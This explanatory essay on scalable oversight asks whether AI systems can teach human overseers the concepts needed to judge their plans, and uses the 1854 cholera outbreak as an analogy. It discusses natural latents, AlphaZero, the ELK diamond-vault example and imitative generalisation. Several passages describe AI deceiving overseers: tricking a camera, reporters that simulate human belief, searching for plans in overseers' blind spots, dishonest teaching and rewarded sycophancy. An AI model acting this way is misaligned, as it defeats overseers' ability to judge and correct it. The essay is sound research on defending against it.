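# Teaching people new concepts so that they can judge the plans of superhuman AI

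## What does it take for a person to judge a plan made by a more capable AI?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the problem in terms of a bounded overseer, who must evaluate and steer a stronger system with far fewer resources and cannot reproduce its reasoning. The overseer, whether one person or a panel, has to approve or reject the AI's plan (for a drug trial or a new power grid, for example) before anyone carries it out.

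Some of the best-known methods for overseeing a more capable AI simplify the question without adding to what the overseer knows. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other until their disagreement narrows to a point that a weaker judge can settle. Another approach, teach-then-approve, adds to the overseer's knowledge. The AI first teaches the ideas its plan depends on, somebody checks that the overseer has learned them, and the overseer then judges the plan. This is slow and takes a lot of human effort, so it is worth doing only when one particular kind of difficulty keeps the reviewer from judging the plan.

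### Length, facts and concepts

Some plans are hard to judge only because they are long. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. A human expert could check the answers given enough time to read the records, but paying for those hours is expensive for one training label. Other plans are hard to judge because they depend on facts the reviewer doesn't have, such as how much load a soil will bear. The reviewer can get those facts by measuring, or by asking someone who has.

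A missing concept is harder to deal with, because neither more time nor more data supplies it. For example, a hypothetical town council in the 1850s must approve a new water supply. Its members believe that most disease comes from inhaling air corrupted by sewage or rotting matter, which *Death and miasma in Victorian London* (Halliday, 2001) describes as the orthodoxy of the period. The water carries cholera because a cesspool leaks into the well, but it is clear and has no smell, so the councillors approve it after looking at it and sniffing it.

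Something close to this happened in London in 1854. The physician John Snow suspected that the public pump in Broad Street, Soho, was spreading cholera, but he hesitated because its water showed so little impurity (*On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, Snow, 1855). Many people living near another pump, in Marlborough Street, avoided its water because it was visibly filthy. The people who died near that pump in early September had been drinking from Broad Street.

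More observation would not have helped. Arthur Hill Hassall, a microscopist working for the government's General Board of Health, found tiny organisms he called vibriones in every drop of cholera patients' discharges. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) explains that he took them for a by-product of the disease, which flourished because cholera had made the gut hospitable, but that later in life he concluded he had been looking at the cholera bacillus.

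Hassall knew the fact but lacked the concept. A fact is a truth about one particular matter, such as that a cesspool lies inches from the lining of a well. A concept can be reused to sort cases a person has never been shown. The council needs, roughly, the concept of "a specific living poison that passes from the sick to the healthy, often in water, and multiplies inside the body". A skill is the ability to do a task, such as building a filter bed or tracing an outbreak, and the council doesn't need it.

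An exchange from the time shows how the concept changes the questions a person asks. Critics argued that if the water carried cholera, everyone who drank it should fall ill. *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease*, Richardson's review of June 1855, quotes Snow's answer that they had mistaken a question of natural history for one of chemistry. A salt spreads evenly through water and becomes weaker, but something that reproduces need not be in every glass, and a little of it can be enough to cause illness. A councillor thinking in chemical terms will ask how much filth is in each gallon, while one who has Snow's idea will ask whose sewage can reach the well.

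The categories can overlap. Official figures on cholera deaths recorded what the foul-air theorists thought important, such as the elevation of the land. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, William Farr, who published the figures, didn't add where the victims got their water until 1853. Before then, a missing concept had looked like missing data. A rough test is whether the reviewer would still approve the bad well if they had unlimited time and a true answer to every question they thought of asking. If they would, they lack a concept.

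Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which covers human oversight in general. In their framework, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The match is loose, but the council goes wrong in interpretation, and they say prior beliefs shape how an overseer interprets information.

### A summary or a lesson

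When an overseer lacks a concept needed to judge a plan, the AI can try to compress the plan, restating its merits and risks in terms the overseer already knows. The overseer can read this summary in a few minutes, but has to trust that it left out nothing important. Teaching the concept takes much longer, and the overseer has to be willing to give up an old belief. The overseer also has to trust the teacher, at least at first, but can then use the concept to judge the next plan and to check the teacher's own claims.

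*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that machines have concepts people lack. It grants that a long enough description in familiar words may exist for any of these concepts, but argues that people cannot think fluently with a paragraph in place of a word. Speakers who had to spell out the meaning of "house" every time would never get to "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument is mostly about convenience, though, and a patient overseer could put up with some inconvenience.

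The cholera record suggests a stronger reason. John Sutherland, the Board of Health's chief inspector, could accurately state Snow's view that the water contained the specific poison of cholera, probably from the evacuations of patients. Yet he wrote that the dispute was "really of no great practical value", since both sides agreed that impure water was dangerous. Paneth and colleagues show that the dispute mattered in practice, because people who blamed vapours spent heavily on spreading lime in the streets and made no provision for isolating the sick. Sutherland had an accurate summary but drew the wrong consequences from it. Similarly, the invented council, given the summary "impure water is dangerous", would hold a glass up to the light and judge the water pure.

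Still, summaries are often good enough. The Board's chemist ranked London's water companies by the organic solids in their water, and Hassall ranked them by the creatures he could count. Both put the Southwark and Vauxhall Company among the worst, as Snow did from the pattern of deaths. Judging water by the old idea of impurity worked wherever filth and infection occurred together, but it failed at Broad Street, where the water held relatively little microscopic life.

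The historian Tullett argues that Victorian surgeons and physicians distrusted smell and denied that odour was a sign of disease-causing matter. A real council might well have had a doctor on hand to say so. But the council still wouldn't have known from this warning what to look for instead.

### Judging without inventing

The council does not have to be as good as the engineer. People often judge things they could not have made, and a lot of work on AI oversight relies on this. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is right from end to end, but can often check a claim that one step doesn't follow from the step before. The paper uses the term "witness" for something that certifies an error, such as a counterexample or a failing test case. In its protocol, AI models search for witnesses,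 and people rule only on the narrow claims that a panel of AI judges cannot settle unanimously.

They tried this in mathematics with eight language models. The models' scores correlated with outside measures of ability, and their rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. They acknowledge that a valid witness proves an answer wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove the answer right. They also say that some domains, such as subjective evaluation, lack the structure the method needs.

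John Snow had strong evidence that water from the Broad Street pump spread cholera. A widow in Hampstead, where there was no cholera at the time, had a bottle of the water brought to her because she preferred it, and she died of the disease. A physician on the Board of Health's own inspection team had uncovered the case, but the Board's scientific committee still saw "no reason to adopt this belief". Neither Snow nor the committee seems to have known about the leaking cesspool, so the committee lacked a fact as well as a concept. Because it thought cholera was mainly caused by bad air, it treated the Hampstead death as an oddity and did not pursue it.

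Theoretical work has the same limit. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents protocols that let a weak verifier check a computation performed by a stronger system. The verifier has a description of the computation but lacks the power to run it. The paper leaves open the problem of verifying a task without such a description, which people face when they train an AI to do something they cannot do themselves.

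The parish's Board of Guardians, however, seems to have needed to know very little to judge Snow's findings. On the evening of 7 September 1854, he reported to the board that of 73 deaths in the area nearest the pump, 61 were of people known to have drunk from it. The pump's handle was removed the next day. Nobody needs a theory of cholera to act on a count like that. But the count could be made only after those people had died, and an overseer who has to rule on a plan in advance has no such evidence.

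### The five steps of teach-then-approve

Suppose the engineer who proposes the well understands cholera and the councillors don't. The engineer, who stands in for the AI, wrote the plan and is also the only one available to teach the councillors about cholera.

1. The AI proposes a plan. The overseer can only judge what the proposal contains. The engineer's prospectus may give the depth of the well and the price per household and leave out the cesspool, which no councillor would think to ask about.

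2. The AI, or someone else, identifies the concept the overseer lacks. Overseers can hardly do this alone, since it means naming an idea they don't have. The AI may do it badly too. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, point out that models often don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers produce good sentences without being able to state the rules. The engineer might decide that the council needs some chemistry and teach it to measure organic solids. That would be true and useful, and could still let the well through.

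3. The AI teaches the concept. Kim and colleagues want models to track what a learner knows and to pitch each lesson just beyond it, at what the learner can manage with help but not alone. It can work: four top grandmasters learned chess concepts drawn from the program AlphaZero. But the concept may lie out of reach, or the learner may fold it into the old theory, as Sutherland did. The teacher may also be dishonest. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach suits high-stakes work with potentially deceptive models poorly, which is awkward, because that is where oversight matters most. Strict honesty doesn't settle it either, since, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out, the framing of true evidence can steer how a judge reads it.

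4. An examiner tests the overseer on held-out cases, meaning cases kept back during the teaching. The council might get a brown, peaty stream that no sewage reaches and a sparkling spring just below a row of privies. A councillor who rejects the stream and passes the spring has picked up some vocabulary. The test fails if its cases resemble the lessons too closely, or if the only answer key comes from the teacher.

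5. The overseer gives the verdict. Understanding is not enough at this point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists ways in which a human reviewer can be present and useless: the person sees too little, arrives too late, can't afford to check, or has no authority to stop the work. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Motives matter as well. London's sanitary reformers had promoted sewers that emptied into the Thames, which, as *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* notes, gave them strong incentives to reject water as the source of cholera. A council that had just paid for such a sewer could pass every test and vote for the well anyway.

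### What teaching could add

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI submits 100 plans, of which 20 are harmful. Five of the 20 have faults that the overseer can recognise with what they already know. The other 15, like the well, can be recognised only with the new concept. Without teaching, the overseer catches at most 5. If teaching lets them recognise 80% of the 15, they catch another 12, for a total of up to 17.

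The harmful share of approved plans falls more than that suggests. Before the teaching, the overseer approves 95 plans, of which 15 are harmful, or about one in six. Afterwards they approve 83, of which 3 are harmful, or about one in 28. These figures assume that they never reject a good plan. A newly taught overseer may well see contamination where there is none, and if they wrongly rejected a tenth of the 80 harmless plans, they would turn down 8 good plans along with the 17 harmful ones.

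Most of the gain comes from the 15 harmful plans that the overseer could not recognise before the lesson. If the overseer could already recognise 18 of the 20, the same lesson would help them catch fewer than two more on average, and a good summary or a few more hours of reading would probably be more worthwhile.

The 80% is also hard to reach, because all five steps have to work. If the steps fail independently, each must work about 96% of the time. If each worked 90% of the time, the overseer would recognise only 59% of the 15, and the total would drop from 17 to about 14.

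## Are there reasons to expect an AI's concepts to be learnable by people?

Teach-then-approve can work only if a person can learn the AI's concept. One reason for hope is that people and AI systems learn about the same world, so they may divide it up in similar ways. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits it into three claims that could be true or false independently.

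Abstractability is the claim that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but somebody predicting the rest of the gearbox needs to know only the gear's angle of rotation. Chaos explains much of this. When balls bounce around a box, tiny uncertainties about their starting positions grow until we can predict only what stays constant, such as the total energy and the number of balls.

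Convergence is the claim that many different kinds of learners find roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people already use in everyday thought and language, like "tree" or "car".

An overseer lacks a concept that nobody has yet, so they need to be able to learn a natural concept when they first meet it, which is slightly different from human-compatibility. People can often do this. Someone who first sees snow at thirty needs only a few examples to learn what it is. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. If adults have a similar stock of unnamed concepts, then teaching mostly means identifying the right one for them.

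### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell give exact conditions under which one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. They work with latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but that no one observes directly. Suppose a model covers two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither part helps you predict the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
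- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it in any small region, and once you know it, knowing how the molecules move in one region doesn't help you predict any more about a region some distance away.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. A mediator L captures all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. A redundant latent R can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of that shared information, and anyone who knows L can work out R.

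Natural latents matter for translation because they are redundant as well as being mediators. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob can compute it from whichever latent he has. Only natural latents guarantee this, because Bob's latent might simply be X₁ or X₂, each of which is trivially a mediator. For Bob to be sure of computing Alice's latent, it must be computable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

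Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, because once Carol knows it, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. The side that came up more often is approximately redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches.

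They measure the approximation in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Someone who has seen only the second batch is uncertain about the winner of the first by 0.058 bits on average. That is about what one would expect, because a thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03. The winner is therefore in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of a half, which happens about 6% of the time.

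The theorem survives this kind of error. For two parts, the approximate version is:

H(R | L) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The left side is your uncertainty about R if you know only L. On the right, the first term measures how far L falls short of being a mediator, and the other two measure how far each part falls short of revealing R. For Carol, the first term is zero because the bias mediates exactly, and the second is zero because she computes the winner from the first batch. So anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about the winner by at most 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's simpler general formula counts the redundancy error twice and gives a bound of about 0.12 bits.

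### What the theorem leaves open

If the AI is Alice and the overseer is Bob, the result guarantees that the overseer could build the new concept out of what they already know, but only for observations on which the two already agree. Let X₁ and X₂ be the cholera deaths in two streets near the Broad Street pump. Someone who blames the local air could forecast these deaths as well as Snow could. On those two streets, "deadly air here" and "infected water here" are effectively the same variable under different names. They differ in Hampstead, where the widow drank the pump's water but breathed different air. An overseer who lacks a concept usually makes different predictions from the AI in just the cases that matter for the plan.

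Whether a concept is natural also depends on how much data the learner has. If Carol flips the coin only once in each batch, the two flips match only two times in three. Seeing one flip leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the other, so neither reveals much about anything they share. With a million flips in each batch, she could easily tell a bias of 0.50 from a bias of 0.51, which she couldn't do reliably with 1,000. An AI with far more data than any person may therefore have concepts that are natural for it but that a person has too little data to support. It could explain the difference between 0.50 and 0.51 in a sentence, but the overseer couldn't check from their own flips which kind of coin they had.

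Human memory also limits which concepts people can learn. The DNA that all trees of one species share is a good candidate for a natural latent, because you can recover it from any healthy tree and it accounts for most of what two unrelated trees have in common. But the DNA sequence is far too long for anyone to learn.

The theorem is about what information determines, regardless of how hard that is to work out. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them from the product can take longer than anyone has. Similarly, the overseer's knowledge might determine the AI's concept without giving the overseer any practical way to learn it.

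Whether information is redundant also depends on how you divide a system into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If you describe them by their two positions, you can tell the side from either one. If you describe them by their midpoint and the gap between them, you can tell the side only from the midpoint, so the information is no longer redundant. One reply is that space and time already divide the world into parts, so any learner will start from roughly the same ones. That seems plausible for trees and gases, but less so for an economy or a mathematical proof.

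### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero offers a fairly clean test of whether an AI's concepts converge with people's, because DeepMind trained it only on games against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in its neural network. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept they fitted a probe, a simple formula for estimating the concept's value from the activity in one layer of the network. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on other positions.

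Many of the probes were accurate, though not perfect. They did much worse on the raw board or on an untrained network, so their accuracy depended on AlphaZero's training. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also worked out how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. After 128,000 steps, the values were close to those human players use.

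This is good evidence that a machine can find human concepts by itself, at least in a game that people invented. But an overseer needs to learn the machine's concepts, and the evidence that people can do this is more mixed. Accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 layers, which suggests that the later layers either choose moves or compute something that wasn't on the list. McGrath and colleagues also searched automatically for other patterns and found many in the later layers that they couldn't explain. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger. Still, grandmasters later learned some new concepts from AlphaZero.

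Separate training runs of AlphaZero also came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the four runs gave one reply probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the remaining two gave the other reply 89% and 86%. This is only mild evidence against convergence, since players have no reason to settle on the same one of two equally good moves. But it shows that the same learning system can develop different preferences even in a domain as narrow as chess.

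### Do different models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations (the sets of numbers by which they encode inputs) converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. One way to test this is to give one network a set of pictures and the other their captions. For each picture-caption pair, the researcher lists its nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many appear on both lists.

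*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity measures can make larger networks look more alike even when they don't represent the world more similarly. On several of these measures, the score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly in proportion to their width. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

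They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a boat, and counting only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures, which compare the overall shape of the representations, disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. Chance has little effect on that overlap, because with ten neighbours among 1,000 items, unrelated networks would share only about 1% of their neighbours.

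*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures depend on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links each network's items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two networks share. After the same correction, agreement on these links also generally rose with the networks' capacity. When the lengths of the links had to match too, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

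Their test was very strict, though. At the setting they call moderate, a shared link keeps only about 37% of its credit if its length differs by 1% between the two networks, so networks could fail the test and still have much the same concepts.

Whether these results support the original hypothesis depends on how much agreement the hypothesis requires. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges the different criteria for agreement in a lattice. The convergence that Huh and colleagues claimed is at the top, and the neighbour overlap they offered as evidence is near the bottom.

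Weaker agreement may be enough for teaching. A concept is used to sort cases, so grouping the same cases together matters more than agreeing on the exact distances between them. The bigger problem is that these studies compare models with other models, all of which learned from photographs people took and text people wrote. Their agreement may come from this shared material, so it is weak evidence about concepts that go beyond it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that representations line up across different kinds of data, but rejects the Platonic explanation.

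### When shared concepts come apart

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more cautious account, based on an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water, but that shape depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, evolved a different shape. Concepts may likewise converge among learners that face similar pressures and diverge when the architecture or training changes.

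Image classifiers are its main example. They agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently label the apple a toaster. Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. The changes that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, the change that made a cloud register as a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow.

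This is worrying for oversight because an AI that searches through thousands of plans for the one that scores best on its own concept may well choose a plan on which its concept and the overseer's version of it disagree. An overseer who sorts ordinary cases correctly after the lesson could still misjudge that plan.

### From shared to teachable

Knowing that people and machines share a concept tells us little about how long it takes to teach. AlphaZero did most of its learning about the value of pieces between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of its training. At 4,096 positions per step, it had gone through about 123 million sampled positions by step 30,000. A human beginner can learn the usual piece values from a teacher in a few minutes.

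The lesson on chess piece values is short because people have already reduced the idea to a handful of numbers and because the beginner knows how the pieces move. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't imply that a new concept will have either advantage. Even the shortest explanation could be long, and the learner might have to master many other concepts first. Physicists all over the world share the concept of a quantum field, but a good student still needs years of preparation to understand it. An overseer who has a month to rule on a plan needs a concept much closer in difficulty to the piece values.

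## Can everything a model learns be explained to people at an affordable cost?

A concept that takes years to learn could still be worth teaching if people couldn't judge an AI's plans without it. But an AI might learn thousands of new concepts, and somebody would have to find a way to explain each one. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered whether AI assistants could help people learn everything another AI has learned. They concluded that safety shouldn't depend on this, because the explaining might take far more computation than training that AI did.

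### The diamond in the vault

In their main example, an AI protects a diamond by running a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to follow. The AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. It then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

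The part of the AI that predicts the video must somehow represent the trick, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. So people could try asking about the trick by training a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions about what is happening in the vault, on simple cases where they already know the answers.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the model has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever the person is right, so the training cases can't distinguish them. If the thief's trick would fool people, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

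Teaching might help to separate them. People who understood more tricks could label cases that would fool an untaught person, and a simulator of an untaught person would get those cases wrong. This differs a little from teach-then-approve, because the learner labels training data instead of judging a plan. But both approaches fail if the AI finds a trick that even the taught person can't understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses facts about transistors that no person knows to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

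They test each idea with a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation can be unlikely, as long as it is plausible. They consider the worst case because they worry that a method that works on today's models could stop working soon after AI overtakes people, leaving too little time to find another.

### AI assistants that do science

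The builder proposes that AI assistants help people extend their understanding by suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments and working through arguments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". They generously assume that the assistants are honest and explain their results as well as they can. Someone who learned the new transistor physics this way could then recognise the attack.

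The breaker replies that explaining what a model learns could be expensive. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, makes a long series of small changes to the numbers inside a network, each intended to reduce its errors. These changes don't have to make sense to anyone, whereas scientists have to understand each change to their picture of the world. There is no particular reason why the two processes should take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. A future model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might cost much more to train than one that only made the predictions.

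Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without safeguards. Suppose training the vault AI takes 100 units of computation, and training assistants that can explain everything it learned takes another 1,000. If the developer has only 10 units for the assistants, people will learn only some of what the AI has learned, and the AI could still use the rest to fool them.

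They don't show that explanation takes this many resources. They accept that a builder could win by proving that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they don't see how to prove it. They also say that either science or gradient descent could need fewer resources to learn a given kind of knowledge.

### Searching for notes that people can use

If gradient descent is so efficient, people could try to use it to improve their own understanding. This is the idea behind imitative generalisation, which *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) describes. It searches for the notes that would best help a person make predictions.

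Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is standing on snow, and you want to label new photographs in which some huskies are on grass. The people helping you know what dogs are but have never heard of huskies. A neural network trained on the old photographs might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky". That rule works on all the old photographs but fails for huskies on grass. A person would find it absurd and prefer the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

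Imitative generalisation uses this human judgement as follows:

1. Propose some notes, z, about how to recognise each breed.
2. Ask people how plausible the notes are in themselves.
3. Show people the old photographs one at a time, and ask how likely the known label would be if the notes were true.
4. Search for the notes, z*, that get the best combined score.
5. Have people use z* to label a random sample of the new photographs, and train a network to imitate them on the rest.

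The search has to consider far too many notes for people to rate them all, so models learn to predict the answers people would give in steps 2 and 3. If D is the set of old photographs x with their labels y, the search looks for the z that maximises:

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all (x, y) in D

The first term is how plausible the notes are, and the second is how well they help people predict the labels. People have already decided what to do when the background changes from snow to grass, so the network in step 5 only has to imitate them on photographs of the same kind.

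The balance between the two terms determines which rule has the better total. Suppose people find the wolf rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. If both rules predict the labels equally well, the wolf rule has the better total. But suppose someone using the wolf rule gives the right label a probability of 95% on each husky photograph, because some huskies look like other breeds, while someone using the snow rule gives it 99%. The snow rule gains a little with each photograph, and after 168 photographs it has the better total.

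An overseer would want a scoring method in which data can outweigh plausibility like this, because otherwise they could never learn anything surprising. People in the 1850s found Snow's theory that a living poison caused cholera implausible, but it deserved to be accepted because it predicted the deaths better than the bad air theory did. But the same scoring will also accept a bad rule that happens to fit the data, so it still needs data on which the good and bad rules make different predictions.

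The notes could also become enormous. Christiano first describes z as a few pages of background material, then suggests it might have to be a whole library, with AI systems debating what it implies and quoting short passages to a human judge. In a later comment, he expects z to be about as large as the neural network it competes with and to look "quite a lot like the weights", the numbers that gradient descent adjusts. A person using notes like these would be looking things up more than learning a concept.

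It is also hard to judge how plausible such a large set of notes is as a whole. Suppose you roll a four-sided die and consider three statements: "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 2 or 3". Each is true half the time and any two are true together a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. If you change the last statement to "the result is 1 or 4", the individual and pairwise probabilities stay the same, but all three statements are now true together a quarter of the time. So someone who can take in only two statements at a time can't tell whether the three contradict each other. In a library of notes, the contradiction could involve hundreds of statements.

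### When "diamond" drops out of the model

Even if the search works perfectly, the breaker can reply that the notes that predict best may not mention diamonds or robbers at all. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. People who adopted such notes could predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. The notes might also keep the word "diamond" but change its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

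Some mismatches between a model's concepts and people's are easy to deal with. If a model records what is at every point in space, you can find the diamond by checking each point. It would be harder to deal with a model that forecasts a society's course from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy models whose parts don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents doesn't resolve this worry, because it doesn't account for how hard it is to find a translation.

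Christiano and colleagues think people can still make some progress, because they can watch how the model makes its predictions instead of having to discover it by doing science. They compare this to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe, along with a way to watch ourselves in it. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But once someone found how its parts truly correspond to everyday objects, the answer might be obviously right, and our understanding might "click into place". They suggest that this could take just a few years.

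This is encouraging for teaching, because it suggests that recognising a good explanation can be much easier than finding one. As a small example, beginners learn the chess piece values far faster than AlphaZero did. Still, a few years is too long for most decisions, and the estimate is only a guess. Christiano and colleagues also asked how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might be given, and didn't find an answer. A feeling of understanding isn't enough, because a translation more complicated than the model itself could contain the structure people hope to find even if the model doesn't.

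One response is to prevent the mismatch by forcing the AI's concepts to stay compatible with people's, as a commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggested when ARC offered prizes for solutions. ARC thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered this. The restriction would presumably also rule out some of the models that predict best. Another proposal is to interpret the network during training and follow each concept from when it first appears, while the network is simpler. That seems sensible, but it could fail if the network later reorganises its concepts all at once.

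### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, who researches how neural networks work internally, proposed a related approach called microscope AI. Developers train a network and study what it has learned, and people then use that knowledge themselves. The network is never allowed to act or give advice. The approach worked on a small scale at OpenAI, where researchers built a collection of images showing what individual neurons in several vision networks respond to. They learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by looking through the images.

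Microscope AI starts with a trained network and tries to extract something people can understand, whereas imitative generalisation searches from the start among things people can understand. The two methods become similar if the notes z are a neural network with labels on its parts. For example, one neuron might be labelled as detecting floppy ears and another as detecting fur. These labels would save a lot of explanation, because someone who couldn't see the photographs would need an extremely long text to identify a husky from the raw pixels, but could do it fairly easily from a list of the features the network had detected.

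The labels have to be right, though. If someone labels the snow detector "husky detector", the notes will work just as well on the old photographs. A person could catch this mistake by noticing that the ears, tail and fur have no effect on the answer. It would be much harder to catch in a network whose features have no human names, and an overseer would most need to learn about those features.

### How strong is the objection?

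The breaker needs only one plausible case in which teaching fails, so these arguments don't show that teaching fails in ordinary cases. They also concern everything the AI has learned, while an overseer needs to understand only the concepts that a particular plan depends on. And once someone has done the work of finding a good explanation, any number of overseers can use it.

However, an AI that searches for plans people will approve can exploit whatever they haven't learned. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to steal the diamond without the camera showing it, and the overseers have learned to recognise 9,900 of them. The overseers will miss one theft in 100 if thieves choose their methods at random, but an AI that tries every method on a model of the overseers' judgement will find the 100 they can't recognise. Teaching people most of what an AI knows is therefore much less useful against an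 AI that searches like this than against ordinary mistakes.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) provides some experimental evidence of how much is lost when what a model learns has to be readable. It compares two ways of improving a language model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to increase a reward. Prompt optimisation leaves the weights alone and has a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, so anything learned has to appear in the text. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did.

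This fits the breaker's argument, but it doesn't prove that some of the learning was impossible to put into words. Prompt optimisation makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones, so prompt optimisation may have searched less well. Giving the optimiser examples of the reinforcement-trained model's behaviour improved the instructions and closed part of the gap.

One task rewarded agreeing with the mistaken ideas of trusting users and correcting those of sceptical ones. The optimised instructions explained how to tell the two groups apart, while the models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned this in their written reasoning. But some instructions still encouraged the bad behaviour after another language model had removed the main description of it, so the effects of a readable text aren't always obvious. Also, a language model followed these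 instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person could learn from them.

Christiano and colleagues also doubt that people need to learn everything. They mainly want honest answers to questions that people can already understand, and they explicitly leave out explaining new concepts. In one of their examples, an AI attributes flu to viruses while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air, and the AI doesn't have to explain viruses to them. Similarly, the council in the cholera example could ask whether the people who drink from the new well will still be healthy in a month. If it could trust the answer, it could reject the well without learning anything about cholera.

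They think there is a good chance that answers like this would be enough to use powerful AI safely. But they admit that such answers wouldn't reveal a clever plan to change people's values slowly, by means that people can't distinguish from chance, and they hope to deal with that problem in another way. Teaching could still help here, because an overseer who understood those means might spot the plan.

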